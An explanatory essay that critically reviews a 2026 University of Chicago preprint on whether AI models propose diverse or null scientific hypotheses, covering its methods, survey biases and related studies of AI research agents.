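# The claim that contemporary AI cannot diverge from or negate existing ideas in science

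## What the paper claims and how its claims have changed

Companies and research groups now use AI systems to search the scientific literature, suggest hypotheses (testable answers to open questions) and plan experiments, hoping to speed up discovery. It is hard to tell how good the AI systems' hypotheses are, partly because earlier evaluations relied on automatic scoring or on small groups of scientists. In June 2026, six researchers at the University of Chicago posted *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which they describe as the largest evaluation so far. They gave 26 AI models the open questions behind scientists' own recent papers, collected the hypotheses the models wrote, and asked the scientists to rate some of them. In total, 6,749 scientists took part.

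The paper's title comes from two findings. AI models propose similar ideas for the same question, which is the failure to "diverge". They also rarely propose that an effect is absent (for example, that a drug does nothing or that two groups do not differ), which is the failure to "negate". By December 2026 the authors had kept the second claim in a milder form and dropped the first from the title.

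Honglin Bao, Siyang Wu, Xiao Liu, Sida Li, Shiyun Cao and James A. Evans wrote the 2026 paper. Bao and Evans designed the study, and Evans, a professor of sociology and data science who directs Chicago's Knowledge Lab, supervised it. Evans had worried about narrowing before. An earlier *Nature* paper by Evans and colleagues, the subject of the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, drew on 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, yet AI adoption shrank the overall range of topics by 4.63%. The 2026 paper examines the ideas that models offer, which come before scientists' choices of what to study.

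The authors declare one competing interest, Evans's affiliation with Google. Five of the 26 models came from Google, so the interest is real, but it is hard to see how it could have tilted the result in the company's favour. All five were in the group whose ideas were most alike, and none was in the group that did better.

### The versions and the new title

The Chicago paper is a preprint, a manuscript that authors post online before a journal's referees have approved it. A journal version may appear months later with a new title and a more cautious conclusion. arXiv, the server that hosts the paper, lets authors replace a preprint and keeps the older versions. The open questions used in the study also came from preprints, in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences.

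Bao and colleagues submitted the first version on 6 June 2026 and the third on 10 August. By 1 December, arXiv listed the paper as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, with a rewritten abstract. The listing gives no date for the change and still shows the August version as the latest.

To see what the rewriting did, a reader needs to know which models the authors tested, how they measured resemblance, and what they counted as a null hypothesis.

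### Two ways of running a language model

All 26 models are large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and then tune to follow instructions. A phone keyboard also predicts text, on a much smaller scale, when it offers "home" after "I'm on my way".

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. For example, to find the number of days between 17 March and 4 June, it first writes out 14 days left in March, 30 in April, 31 in May and 4 in June, and then gives the total of 79. A non-reasoning model produces a number straight away.

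The extra reasoning step can matter a good deal in research tasks. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports a test in which models checked hypotheses against data where the right verdict was already known. Qwen3-32B, an LLM that can run with or without reasoning, got 30% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones without it, and 70% and 50% with it. Reasoning does not guarantee a better result than another model's direct answers, since GPT-4o, which answers directly, got 80% of the easy cases, though only 30% of the hard ones.

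Reasoning is therefore partly a setting. Some of the nineteen models that Bao and colleagues class as non-reasoning can also reason, but the study ran them with reasoning turned off. Its findings about this group apply to models that answer directly, and some of the same models might have been classed as reasoning models if the setting had been on. The word "contemporary" in the first title also needs a date. The newest models tested came out in 2025, so even in June 2026 the paper was describing the previous year's models.

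### How resemblance becomes a number

The claim that ideas resemble one another depends on a way to measure resemblance between texts. The paper uses embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings.

Paint works the same way. Suppose a shop records every green it mixes as two numbers, the litres of yellow and the litres of blue. One green is (2, 1). A tin twice the size, (4, 2), holds exactly the same colour, and (1, 2) is a bluer green. What matters for the colour is the direction in which the pair of numbers points, and the size of the tin is irrelevant. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such directions agree:

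$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The formula multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products, and divides the sum to remove the effect of size. For (2, 1) and (4, 2), the result is 10/10 = 1, which means they have the same direction. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is 4/5 = 0.8. The first green, (2, 1), scores about 0.45 against pure blue, (0, 3). Sentences can be compared in the same way, using an embedding model that represents each one with hundreds of numbers. No person decides what each number stands for.

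Embeddings mostly capture what a sentence is about. "Evening coffee delays sleep" and "evening coffee does not delay sleep" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model will usually place them close together even though they contradict each other. A model that began to propose that effects are absent would therefore hardly look more diverse by this measure. The two claims in the first title need separate evidence, so Bao and colleagues measure divergence with embeddings and negation with a text classifier that detects statements of absence.

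### Two things called a null hypothesis

"Evening coffee makes no difference to how long people sleep" is a null hypothesis. Scientists use the term "null hypothesis" in two ways, only one of which concerns imagination.

In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is an assumption that researchers set up in order to see whether the data count against it. They ask how often results at least as extreme as theirs would turn up if the null were true, and if the answer is less than one time in twenty (the usual threshold), they reject it. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026), a paper on a method for generating research ideas with LLMs, has a typical example. The aim was to show that proposals guided by scientific laws beat a proposal that the model wrote directly. The first null hypothesis was accordingly that the best of five law-guided proposals would score no higher than the direct one:

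$$H_0:\ \max(s_1,\dots,s_5) \le s_0$$

where $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the scores of the guided proposals and $s_0$ is the score of the direct one. The scores from LLM judges and those from human experts both led to its rejection. This null was never likely to survive. If all six proposals were equally good and the scores fell at random, the best of the five would beat the sixth five times out of six. Nobody offers a null like that as an answer to anything. It is there to be knocked down.

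The other use is the one that matters for the Chicago paper. A sleep researcher might argue that coffee no longer affects sleep in people who drink it every evening, and might expect a study to confirm this. Here the absence of an effect is the proposed answer. It is interesting only because most people expect an effect. As Bao and colleagues write, a claim of absence "presupposes a backdrop of prior expectation". A study of twelve people that finds no significant difference does not show that there is no effect, because so small a study would miss most real effects. The researcher needs an estimate precise enough to rule out any effect worth caring about, such as one that puts the change in sleep between three minutes less and three minutes more.

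The August text defines null hypotheses as explicit claims of no relationship, no effect or no difference. The later abstract uses the phrase "substantive null hypotheses". The added adjective is an improvement, because a statistician could fairly have objected to the earlier wording on the grounds that any LLM will write out the null for a standard test.

### What happened to "diverge"

The abstract under the first title states that non-reasoning models "collapse into a narrow 'hivemind' of similar ideas", while reasoning models "roam a wider hypothesis space". The body of the paper states more directly that reasoning models "diverge from one another, from non-reasoning models, and from humans". The first title therefore denied, for AI in general, the divergence that the text reported for reasoning models.

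In the later abstract, Bao and colleagues describe reasoning models as "indistinguishable from human authors in diversity", which conflicts with the claim that contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge. If they are right about reasoning models, the finding applies only to models that answer directly. The new title does not mention divergence.

"Indistinguishable" is itself a null claim. It means that a comparison showed no difference, and the strength of that evidence depends on how small a difference the comparison could have detected.

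The word "divergent" is also ambiguous, and neither abstract resolves this. To most readers, a divergent idea is one that departs from what a field already believes, but the study's main measure of diversity is how far the ideas for one question lie from each other. A set of models could match human authors on this measure while every idea stayed within the accepted view, and could score low on it while all proposing the same unorthodox idea. The August version also applies "divergent" to the published literature, in an analysis of 39 million papers. Evidence for one of these senses does not carry over to the others.

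### What happened to "negate"

The claim about negation became weaker. Bao and colleagues wrote in the earlier abstract that "no model class spontaneously proposes null hypotheses", but in the later one they wrote that every model proposes them far less often than humans do. The later wording is closer to the body of the paper, where they had reported from the start that humans proposed null hypotheses infrequently and that every LLM on the panel did so even less often.

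The difference between "none" and "few" matters in practice. Suppose a model proposes an absence once in every hundred hypotheses. A scientist who asks for three hundred can expect about three and can pick them out, but if the rate were zero, asking for more would not help.

The earlier sentence also depended heavily on the word "spontaneously". The models were asked for hypotheses but not specifically for null ones, so the study shows what they tend to write when left to choose. A low rate of null hypotheses under an open-ended request cannot establish that the models lack the imagination for them, which would mean they are unable to produce them. "Rarely", in the new title, fits the evidence better because it describes frequency.

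The new title has a problem too. The study counted only sentences that claim no effect, no difference or no relationship, and "says no" covers more than that. Researchers who proposed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers rejected the accepted view that stress and acid were to blame, but the count would miss a proposal like theirs because it asserts an effect.

The finding that AI rarely hypothesizes absences came from a classifier that Bao and colleagues ran on hypotheses from both models and humans, not from the ratings of thousands of scientists. The scientists rated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. For the classifier comparison, they only checked whether software had correctly extracted the hypotheses in their own papers, and nearly 99% were satisfied that it had.

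## How the study collected AI hypotheses and scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues began with the full text of 121,640 preprints posted after 2023. About 68% came from bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, 20% from medRxiv, its sister server for medicine, and 3% from ChemRxiv, a chemistry server. The other 9% came from three servers for psychology, education and general social science. Nearly nine-tenths of the preprints were therefore in biology or medicine, although the paper's title refers to "science".

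The study doesn't cover physics, mathematics or computer science because the team left out arXiv, where researchers in those fields usually post. One reason was that about 73% of arXiv's papers are in computing, mathematics, statistics or electronic engineering, where researchers often build or prove something and have no hypothesis to test. That is a fair reason, but it means the study doesn't show whether AI can come up with a new conjecture or algorithm. The other reason was that developers routinely train LLMs on the full texts of arXiv papers, so a model might repeat a paper's hypothesis from memory instead of generating its own.

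### Had the models already seen the papers?

Bao and colleagues argue that the other servers are mostly absent from training data. arXiv supplies structured source files in bulk, while ChemRxiv, PsyArXiv and SocArXiv mainly offer PDFs, and licences make large-scale copying harder. They add that bioRxiv and medRxiv restrict automated crawling of their websites. This last point is weaker than it looks, because companies could get the papers without crawling. bioRxiv (2020) announced bulk access to the full text of all its articles for text mining, through Amazon's storage service, and bioRxiv's *An XML Repository of All medRxiv Articles is Now Available* (2021) announced the same for medRxiv. These two servers supplied 88% of the study's papers. It is hard to know whether AI companies used this access, since most disclose little about their training data.

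The team also searched directly for 8,000 non-arXiv preprints from 2024 in a sample of Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. They split the preprints into paragraphs and counted a paragraph as a match if more than half of its ten-word sequences appeared in the sample. Only four paragraphs matched, and all four consisted of stock phrases.

This check was almost certain to come back clean. According to *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the dataset's web pages come from snapshots that end in 2023, so they cannot include a preprint posted in 2024. The sample was also small, with 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) out of about 3 trillion, or roughly one part in 300. Even if all 8,000 preprints had been in Dolma, a random sample of that size would have contained only about 26 of them. A clean result for Dolma is also weak evidence about a commercial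 model from 2025, whose developer could have used newer text.

I doubt that this gap undermines the claim about null hypotheses. A model that had memorized the papers would repeat the authors' null hypotheses along with their other hypotheses, so its rate of null hypotheses would be closer to theirs. Memorization is a more serious worry for the claim that models' ideas resemble one another, because several models could repeat the same published answer. But their ideas should then also be close to the authors' own, and Bao and colleagues report that non-reasoning models resemble one another more than any model resembles the humans.

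### From a finished paper to an open question

A finished paper contains both a question and its answer. Bao and colleagues needed to give the models only the question, so they had o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, separate the two. For example, a preprint might be about joint-liability loans, in which a lender requires the members of a small group to cover the debt of any member who fails to pay.

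The imaginary preprint is about why such groups repay so reliably. The human hypothesis is its proposed answer, that members pay because they fear losing their neighbours' respect. The context would cover how the loans work and earlier findings about repayment, and the puzzle might be "What explains repayment in joint-liability groups?"

The team instructed o3-mini to extract the human hypotheses from the full text of each paper. It was to include only hypotheses that the paper stated explicitly and that were central to its argument, leaving out side assumptions and interpretations of particular tables or figures. If it found none, the team dropped the paper. In a separate step, o3-mini rewrote the introduction and any related-work section as a context and puzzle. The prompt included the human hypotheses so that the model could avoid revealing them.

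Avoiding that is hard. One example in the prompt concerns androgens, a group of sex hormones. The bad version of the puzzle includes an explanation of how falling androgen levels in old age make stomach disease more likely. The good version is "How do androgen levels influence the development of gastric diseases?" This leaves out the mechanism, but it still names the hormone and implies that it has an effect. A puzzle about how joint liability improves repayment would have the same defect, and would make it hard to answer that it doesn't.

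The team then used a filter to catch any of the authors' hypotheses that remained in the context or puzzle. The filter used embeddings to compare every sentence of the context and puzzle with the hypotheses, and discarded both if any sentence had a cosine similarity above 0.82. To set this threshold, the team had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, write 20,000 paraphrases of 1,000 human hypotheses. A cut-off of 0.82 caught 95% of the paraphrases.

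The filter guards reasonably well against copying but poorly against hints. In the loan example, it should catch "Borrowers repay to keep the respect of their neighbours". It would probably let through "Members of a group usually live in the same village", which hints at the answer without restating it. It would also miss about one paraphrase in twenty.

The scientists who wrote the preprints rated the extraction by choosing one of four answers, the worst of which was "hallucinations". The nearly 99% who were satisfied with the hypotheses and the 99.7% who accepted the context and puzzle include everyone who did not choose that answer. A scientist who found the extraction "OK with some deviations" therefore counts as satisfied. For the loan paper, a deviation could be as small as a missing qualification or as large as a change in which borrowers the hypothesis covers.

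### The 26 models and their instructions

The team tested models from eight companies. These included reasoning models, non-reasoning models, and two deep research systems, which are LLMs that search the web in several steps before they answer.

| Type | Number | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 19 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 (OpenAI); Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B (Google); LLaMA 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B (Meta); Grok-3, Grok-3-mini (xAI); Phi-3-mini, Phi-4 (Microsoft); Mixtral 8×7B, Ministral 3B (Mistral AI); DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek); Qwen-Turbo (Alibaba) |
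| Reasoning | 5 | o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini (OpenAI); DeepSeek R1 0528 (DeepSeek) |
| Deep research | 2 | o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI); Tongyi-deep-research (Alibaba) |

The oldest of these, Mixtral 8×7B, dates from December 2023, so the "contemporary" AI in the first title spans about two years of models. They include no 2026 frontier models and no models from Anthropic.

The reasoning and non-reasoning groups also differ in developer and model size. Four of the five reasoning models come from OpenAI, so comparing the groups partly means comparing OpenAI with other developers. The non-reasoning group includes some very small models. Ministral 3B has three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, whereas the largest LLaMA model in the study has 405 billion. A company choosing a model for serious research would be unlikely to pick one of the small ones.

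Deep research systems could search the live web, and the preprints were already online, so a system could in principle have found the paper its puzzle came from. The leakage filter cannot solve this problem. The instructions asked for ideas not yet in the literature, so a system that found the loan preprint would have had reason to avoid that paper's hypothesis and propose another.

Every model received the same prompt, with instructions to act as an experienced scientist writing a paper about the puzzle and to propose "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses. The hypotheses were to be creative and untested, not vague statements about promising directions. For the loan puzzle, a model might propose that groups repay better when their members work in different trades, because a bad harvest then hurts only some of them.

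This is a demanding request, and the human hypotheses arose under different conditions. Scientists choose their questions over months, and the data have usually supported the hypotheses in a finished preprint. The models had a short text and no data. The word "publishable" may also have steered them away from null hypotheses, which journals publish less readily. The results show how these models respond to this prompt, and a different prompt might have produced a different mix of ideas.

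### What the scientists were asked to do

Each invited author received an email with a link to an online survey that took about 15 minutes. The survey contained five AI hypotheses based on the author's own preprint. The team picked hypotheses that differed clearly in meaning, with a balance between reasoning models and chat models.

This selection makes good use of a scientist's time, but the five hypotheses were not a random sample of what the models wrote. If fifteen models had all proposed that loan groups repay because their members know one another well, the author would probably have seen that idea only once. Reasoning models were also overrepresented relative to their number. The average rating is therefore not what a scientist should expect for the first idea from a typical model.

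Survey recipients first said whether they were an author of the paper and how well they remembered it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team used ratings only from people who answered 3 or higher. After reviewing the extracted context, puzzle and hypotheses, participants could not continue until they had correctly answered every question in a test of the rating criteria. One question asked which was more likely to be true, that regular exercise reduces the risk of heart disease or that drinking two litres of soda a day improves memory. Another asked which of two hypotheses was easier to test. Such easy questions can screen out inattentive participants, but passing them does not show that two scientists mean the same thing by "novel".

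Participants then rated each of the five hypotheses, shown in random order, from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Written descriptions explained what 1, 5 and 9 meant. A 5 for probability, for example, meant that the hypothesis was as likely to be true as false. After rating all five, participants said how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper, which is the measure of willingness to pursue.

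The description of a 9 for feasibility gave scientists an explicit reminder that null hypotheses, which claim "no relationship" between two things, were acceptable. The models' prompt contained no such reminder.

Participants knew that AI had written the ideas, and the survey included no ideas from other scientists for a blind comparison. The recruitment email told them that some scientists in a pilot study had found the ideas thought-provoking, while the rest had found them plausible but vague. The consent page warned that some hypotheses might be deliberately weak. All this could have lowered the scores, or at least made people look for vagueness. This matters less when comparing the five hypotheses that a scientist rated, because the same warnings applied to all five.

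### Who answered, and who did not

The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (about 6.0%) took part. The analysis uses 25,139 rating sets from 5,259 of them, or about 4.7% of those invited. A rating set is one scientist's scores for one hypothesis on all four questions, so these scientists supplied nearly five sets each on average. The abstract of the August version attributes the rating sets to all 6,749 participants, which overstates the number of raters by more than a quarter.

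A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answered would have given different ratings from those who did not. Any such bias would mainly affect the ratings, since the claims about divergence and negation come from comparing texts.

Within each of the four broad fields, Bao and colleagues found no significant differences between respondents and non-respondents in academic age, publications, citations or the share of earlier papers that involved AI. They also compared the topics of respondents' papers with those of the full corpus across 117 subtopics and found a correlation of 0.98. But cardiovascular medicine accounts for 11.35% of the medical preprints in the corpus and 7.82% of those by respondents, and cognitive psychology is over-represented among the social scientists who responded, at 18.32% against 14.61% in the corpus.

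The subtopic comparison can't show whether scientists in some fields responded more often than those in others, because its percentages add up to 100 within each field. The figures would be the same if social scientists had answered three times as often as doctors. Social scientists may in fact have answered more often. Medicine supplied more than twice as many preprints as social science, yet Bao and colleagues say it had considerably fewer rated examples when they train a model on the ratings.

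A further check deals with this better. The team estimated each scientist's chance of responding from their field, age, publications, citations and earlier AI use, and then gave more weight to the kinds of people who seldom responded:

$$w_i = \frac{\Pr(S=1)}{\hat p(X_i)}$$

Here $\Pr(S=1)$ is the overall chance that an invited scientist ends up in the sample, and $\hat p(X_i)$ is the estimated chance for someone with scientist $i$'s characteristics. If 5% of all invited scientists respond but only 2.5% of senior chemists do, each senior chemist who responds counts twice. When the team repeated its main analysis with these weights, the estimates barely changed. Only the estimate for earlier AI use changed by more than about 0.02, and it was too imprecise to mean much with or without the weights.

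Weighting can correct only for measured characteristics, and the team did not measure what non-respondents thought of AI. Suppose half of the invited scientists like AI, half dislike it, and the two groups are identical in field, age, publications, citations and earlier AI use. If 7% of the first group and 3% of the second respond, scientists who like AI make up 70% of the sample. Weighting does not change that share, because the groups match on every characteristic used to calculate the weights. If those who like AI give an average score of 6 and those who dislike it give 4, the survey average is 5.4, but the average for all invited scientists would be 5.

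The bias could equally run the other way, with annoyed scientists more likely to respond. Bao and colleagues report that they revised their invitation to welcome the whole range of views after early emails drew hostile messages from some scientists and offers of collaboration from others. Strong feelings evidently led some people on both sides to write back. How many of the roughly 105,000 who did not take part felt the same way is unknown and cannot be determined from their publication records.

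## Whether AI models propose the same ideas

To test whether the ideas were the same, Bao and colleagues converted every hypothesis, whether from a model or a human author, into an embedding. They then measured how similar the hypotheses for a single paper were to each other, and how widely the hypotheses from each group of models were spread around the puzzles.

### Measuring similarity and spread

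The loan puzzle shows how both measurements work. Suppose three models explain why joint-liability groups repay. Model A proposes that members watch one another, model B that members fear losing their neighbours' respect, and model C that members work in different trades and so rarely get into trouble at the same time. Suppose also that an embedding has only three numbers, which happen to track talk of loans, of social pressure and of economic risk. The three hypotheses might be A = (4, 2, 0), B = (4, 3, 0) and C = (4, 0, 2). Then

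$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{16+6+0}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{25}}\approx 0.98, \qquad \cos(A,C)=\frac{16+0+0}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{20}}=0.80$$

C is a completely different explanation from A, but the pair still scores 0.80 because both are about loans. A single score is therefore not very informative, and the useful comparison is between groups of models that answered the same puzzles.

For the second measurement, Bao and colleagues treated each hypothesis as a displacement, the step from the puzzle to the hypothesis. If the puzzle's embedding is (4, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 2, 0) for A, (0, 3, 0) for B and (0, 0, 2) for C. A and B now point in exactly the same direction, and C points in another. The subtraction doesn't change how far apart the three are, but it allows hypotheses about loans and hypotheses about stomach disease to go on one map, each plotted as a departure from its own puzzle.

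The team drew these maps in two and three dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm that places texts with similar embeddings close together. They measured a group's spread by averaging its standard deviations along each axis. They then repeated both steps with UMAP, another mapping algorithm.

### What the comparison found

Hypotheses from non-reasoning models resembled one another more than those of any other group (p < 0.001). Hypotheses from reasoning models were less like one another, less like those from non-reasoning models and less like those of the human authors. They also covered a wider region of the map (p < 0.010 in two dimensions, p = 0.018 in three). The UMAP version gave the same result. Model size alone did not explain the difference. Bao and colleagues suggest that working through intermediate steps has an effect similar to consulting several people with different views.

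They found no evidence that models from the same company resemble one another more than models from different companies. Putting the same question to Google's, Meta's and Microsoft's chat models may therefore not produce more varied answers than putting it to several models from one company.

The p values don't measure how large the gaps are. Four of the five reasoning models come from OpenAI, so some of the difference may be due to that company's training.

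The comparison between reasoning models and humans is the weakest part of the study. According to the August text, it supports "no robust conclusions", so there is little evidence for the word "indistinguishable" in the later abstract. Each puzzle also came from a single paper, so only one team of humans answered it, while up to 26 models did. The study therefore cannot show how much a hundred economists would differ if each had to explain the same loan repayments.

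The divergence claim holds only in a narrower form. Models from 2023 to 2025 that answered directly tended towards the same ideas when given one puzzle and one prompt.

### What the measurements can miss

The t-SNE map is a poor basis for measuring spread. t-SNE keeps close neighbours close, but it does not keep long distances in proportion, and it tends to stretch crowded regions and shrink sparse ones. That could make a tightly packed group look more varied than it is, which may have hidden part of the gap between the two kinds of model. UMAP distorts distances in similar ways, so getting the same result with it adds little support. Measuring spread in the full embeddings would have avoided the problem. Pairwise similarity does use the full embeddings, so this objection does not affect the main finding about non-reasoning models.

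A second problem with the map is that the version Bao and colleagues show for Google's models pools 10,000 papers, so its spread measures how much a model's departures vary from one puzzle to the next. Two models could both range widely by this measure and still give identical answers to every puzzle, so pairwise similarity is again the better evidence.

Embeddings also reflect wording, which is why the leakage filter missed one paraphrase in twenty. The measure therefore overstates how similar chat models' ideas are if those models share a writing style, and how varied reasoning models' ideas are if those models vary their phrasing more.

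One alternative is to have an LLM read the proposals and group those that express the same idea. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, used this method and had five PhD-level researchers check 150 pairs of proposals. The researchers agreed with 84% of the pairs that the LLM had grouped together and 73% of those it had separated. This method has its own bias towards too much variety, since about a quarter of the pairs that the LLM counted as different ideas looked like the same idea to a human expert.

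None of these measures shows whether an idea is original, and judges' first impressions are not a reliable guide either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI research agents, describes an experiment in which judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared. Neither result shows how similar the model's ideas were to one another.

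### The same task for many people

The comparison missing from science, in which many people and many models respond to the same prompt, has been made in other areas. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used college admissions essays, a task asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, and a problem about dealing with another person. They scored each answer on how far it lay from the dense clusters of answers and how poorly it fitted any single cluster. Among uses for a brick, building something falls in a dense cluster, grinding the brick down to make dye lies far from the clusters, and using bricks for a giant game of Jenga falls between them.

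Moon and colleagues repeatedly drew 120 human answers and 120 from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, and scored them together using the full embeddings. The human answers scored higher by 0.99 standardised units for essays, 1.30 for object uses and 1.14 for the interpersonal problem. The human answers still scored higher, by 1.51, when GPT-5-mini was replaced with 66 different models that each supplied one list of uses for a brick. This supports the Chicago finding that switching between models adds little variety.

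This would matter less if the extra human answers were bad, so the team scored human answers by their distance from AI answers only and compared the scores with nine measures of quality or achievement. On five measures, people whose answers were further from the AI's did better, and the other four showed no clear relationship. Essays one standard deviation further away scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on creativity. The links to the writers' SAT scores (0.10) and college grades (0.05) were much weaker. None of these tasks tests specialist knowledge, and an unusual use for a brick is much easier to come up with than an unusual explanation of a disease.

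One of their results is directly relevant to reasoning models. Software gave higher creativity scores to human essays that added more to the overall range of ideas (a standardised slope of 0.67), but this relationship was much weaker among AI essays (0.05). Moon and colleagues explain this by citing earlier work in which models varied their wording while repeating a few underlying ideas. Some of the wider spread that the Chicago team found could have the same cause.

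### Science papers as the comparison

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared scientific ideas from LLMs with a human baseline of published papers. They ran five LLMs in five set-ups, from a single prompt to groups of agents (LLMs that work through several steps and use tools) that review each other's hypotheses. Each run started from five related papers, and every set-up except the single prompt could search for more. The runs produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas.

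They measured how spread out the ideas were by the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between ideas in the same area. AI ideas scored 0.554 and human papers 0.599, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. The gap appeared in eleven of the twelve fields, all but mathematics. It was largest for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five models, at 0.518 against 0.585. When they compared only ideas from different LLMs, the AI score rose only to 0.570.

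These numbers probably make the models look narrower than they are. An agent that combines five papers into one idea will tend to produce something close to their average, and such averages vary less than individual papers do, just as the average heights of school classes vary less than the heights of pupils. A human who had to combine the same five papers might produce something similar.

A similar problem affects their measure of originality, the distance between an idea and the five starting papers. AI ideas scored 0.322 and later human papers scored 0.410. But each human paper only had to cite one of the five, so it could be far from the other four.

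The comparisons between AI set-ups are fairer, because every set-up started from the same papers. Ideas from a single prompt were the closest to those papers, at a distance of 0.265. Ideas from Agent Laboratory, in which several agents discuss a proposal under instructions to produce something unlike anything seen before, were the furthest, at 0.382. But they were also the most similar to one another, with the lowest breadth of any set-up (0.541). This is good evidence that a set-up can produce more original ideas without producing more varied ones.

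Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found convergence in newer models too. Twelve frontier models from four providers gave similar hypotheses in two areas of natural science, both when interpreting a result and when answering an open question. The researchers attribute this to preference tuning, in which developers train a model towards answers that human raters like, because raters tend to like familiar answers. They argue that adding agents to criticise and rank ideas cannot fix this, since the agents only choose among ideas that the underlying model has already produced.

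### What happens when agents do the research

AI agents that run experiments, rather than only proposing hypotheses, might reach new ideas through their results. In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported on a study of some 900 agents in 35 laboratories. The study is *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, which Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates to 19 November.

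In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents shared a preprint server and chat rooms for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. People chose the research topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Two Gemini models then compared 202 of the studies with matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. The agents' studies scored about two points higher out of ten for rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty.

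That deficit is small, but the agents appear to do far worse in a second comparison, which covered continual learning, the problem of training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Of the 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the 125 agent studies. However, the human papers had all been accepted by leading conferences, where reviewers often reject work that offers nothing new, and the agents' studies had not gone through such a filter. The gap between typical human work and typical agent work is therefore likely to be smaller.

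Neither comparison measures how much the agents' ideas resembled each other. In one of the study's controlled trials, which comes closer to measuring this, agents that could see each other's scores converged on whichever approach took an early lead. The way people organise a group of agents can therefore narrow the group's ideas, whatever the models can do.

Organisation can also help. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used Station, a simulated research community in which six agents running on Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models choose their own directions. They gave the agents the question and materials from each of three machine-learning papers, but withheld the findings and switched off web access. One question was whether an AI system trained by trial and error on a box-pushing game forms internal plans.

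The Station agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Two other research systems, given the same experiment time, rediscovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. Du and Chung had added a supervising agent that kept the others on their chosen directions for a minimum period, and regular prompts to reconsider whether the work mattered. Without these additions, the share of findings rediscovered on the planning paper fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

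The planning paper dates from 2025 and the models from 2026, so the paper could have been in their training data. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of the rival systems used the same three models and recovered at most 19.2% of that paper's findings.

Rediscovery tests whether agents can reach conclusions that humans have already reached, which is nearly the opposite of divergence, so the agents' other proposals are more relevant. Du and Chung asked one author of the planning paper, which Chung co-wrote, to rate 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author rated 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and commented that they dwelt on minor details. One person's opinion of rival ideas about their own topic is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agents lacked judgment about which differences matter.

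At least one of the agents' departures was successful. A model trained on number sequences that another model generated can acquire that model's preference for cats. The agents found that this transfer fails when the trainable add-on to the model being trained is large, and that training the add-on only in the early layers restores the transfer. Researchers had independently reported part of this pattern, but Du and Chung know of no earlier report of the early-layer fix.

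### Attempts to widen the range

If training had permanently narrowed what a model can propose, changing the request would make little difference. In fact it makes a large one. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of testing. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 for 300 new combinations of three blocks each, and counted how many distinct ideas the 300 really amounted to. Their measure is the Vendi score:

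$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, of a table that records how similar each pair of ideas is. Two completely different ideas that each appear twice give two eigenvalues of ½ and two of zero, for a score of 2. Three hundred completely different ideas would score 300.

Claude's score was 56.5 when the team asked for the 300 combinations in separate conversations. It rose to 197.9 when Claude produced all 300 in one conversation, with access to its earlier suggestions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 97.4 to 182.7. The Chicago study questioned its models separately, so no model had access to the others' proposals. A scientist who asks one model for a long list and tells it not to repeat itself may get much more variety than the Chicago results suggest.

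Artiles and colleagues wanted to go further and find ideas that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of. They trained one small model to estimate how plausibly three blocks could appear in the same paper, and another to estimate how close a combination lies to the past work of 39,791 authors. They then ranked all 3.35 million possible combinations, with

$$F_\beta = (1-\beta)\,z_C + \beta\,z_U$$

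where $z_C$ is the standardised score for plausibility and $z_U$ the standardised score for distance from existing authors. They set $\beta$ at 0.7, which favours distance. An LLM wrote up the top 300 as proposals, and their Vendi score was 225.2.

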